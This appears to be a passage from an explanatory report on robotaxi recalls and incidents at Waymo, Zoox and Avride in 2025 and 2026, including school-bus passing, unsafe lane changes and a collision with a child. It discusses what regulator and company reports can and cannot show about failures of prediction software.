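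Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents of robotaxis illegally passing school buses in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

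The later incidents may not have had the same cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

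Zoox's December 2025 recall also involved standing vehicles. Its robotaxis crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists "mislabeled double parked vehicles" as one of several causes. The report does not explain the mislabelling, but the software may have mistaken queuing cars for parked ones and tried to go round them. Zoox found 62 unnecessary crossings and no collisions.

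### Cases from 2026

No US recall report from 2026 appears to give a wrong prediction of what another road user would do as the cause of a crash. The closest case involves Avride, whose self-driving cars carry a human operator. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes involving Avride cars in Dallas and Austin. Some of the cars changed lanes into other vehicles, and some failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane.

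Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the unsafe lane changes to software that could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The software may have expected other drivers to give way, but Avride does not mention prediction. Its updates change planning by restricting sideways movements and blocking a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict.

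On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had got out of a queued car and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, gives no probable cause. If the queue hid the child until she stepped out, a predictor would have had no earlier movement on which to base a prediction.

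Other recent recalls concern the road or its rules. They cover flooded roads (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*), freeway construction zones (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)) and a fire scene hidden by smoke (Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*). In November 2026, Waymo also recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

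### What incident reports can establish

Incident reports are good evidence of how a prediction can fail. Companies have recordings of what the sensors detected and what the software forecast, and they can replay a crash with different software. They vary in how much of this they publish. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash lists the pedestrian's classification and predicted path each time the classification changed, which shows that losing her tracking history was only part of the problem. Most recall reports are written by the company responsible, summarise the fault in a paragraph, and omit the probabilities that the software gave to other outcomes.

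Without those records, observers can easily blame the wrong part of the software. In May 2025, for example, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then started to move. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car, so a better predictor would not have helped. From outside, however, the robotaxi could seem to have wrongly predicted that the rider would move out of the way.

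The reports do not show how often predictions fail, because most wrong forecasts do no harm and never reach a regulator. The size of a recall is also a poor guide, because it counts every car with the software. Cruise recalled 300 cars after a single collision. Police issued 12 tickets for the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate. That is roughly one ticket per 1.2 million miles, but hardly any of those miles included a stopped school bus. A useful rate would divide the number of failures by the number of stopped school buses the cars met, but the recall report gives neither number.

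Crash rates for driverless fleets measure the whole system rather than prediction alone, and the planner and brakes can stop a wrong forecast from becoming a crash. A fleet with a low rate of serious crashes can therefore still have a fault that makes every car mispredict the same unusual vehicle. Waymo says its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), but this is its own comparison and does not cover Zoox or Avride. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found records of hundreds of other incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.
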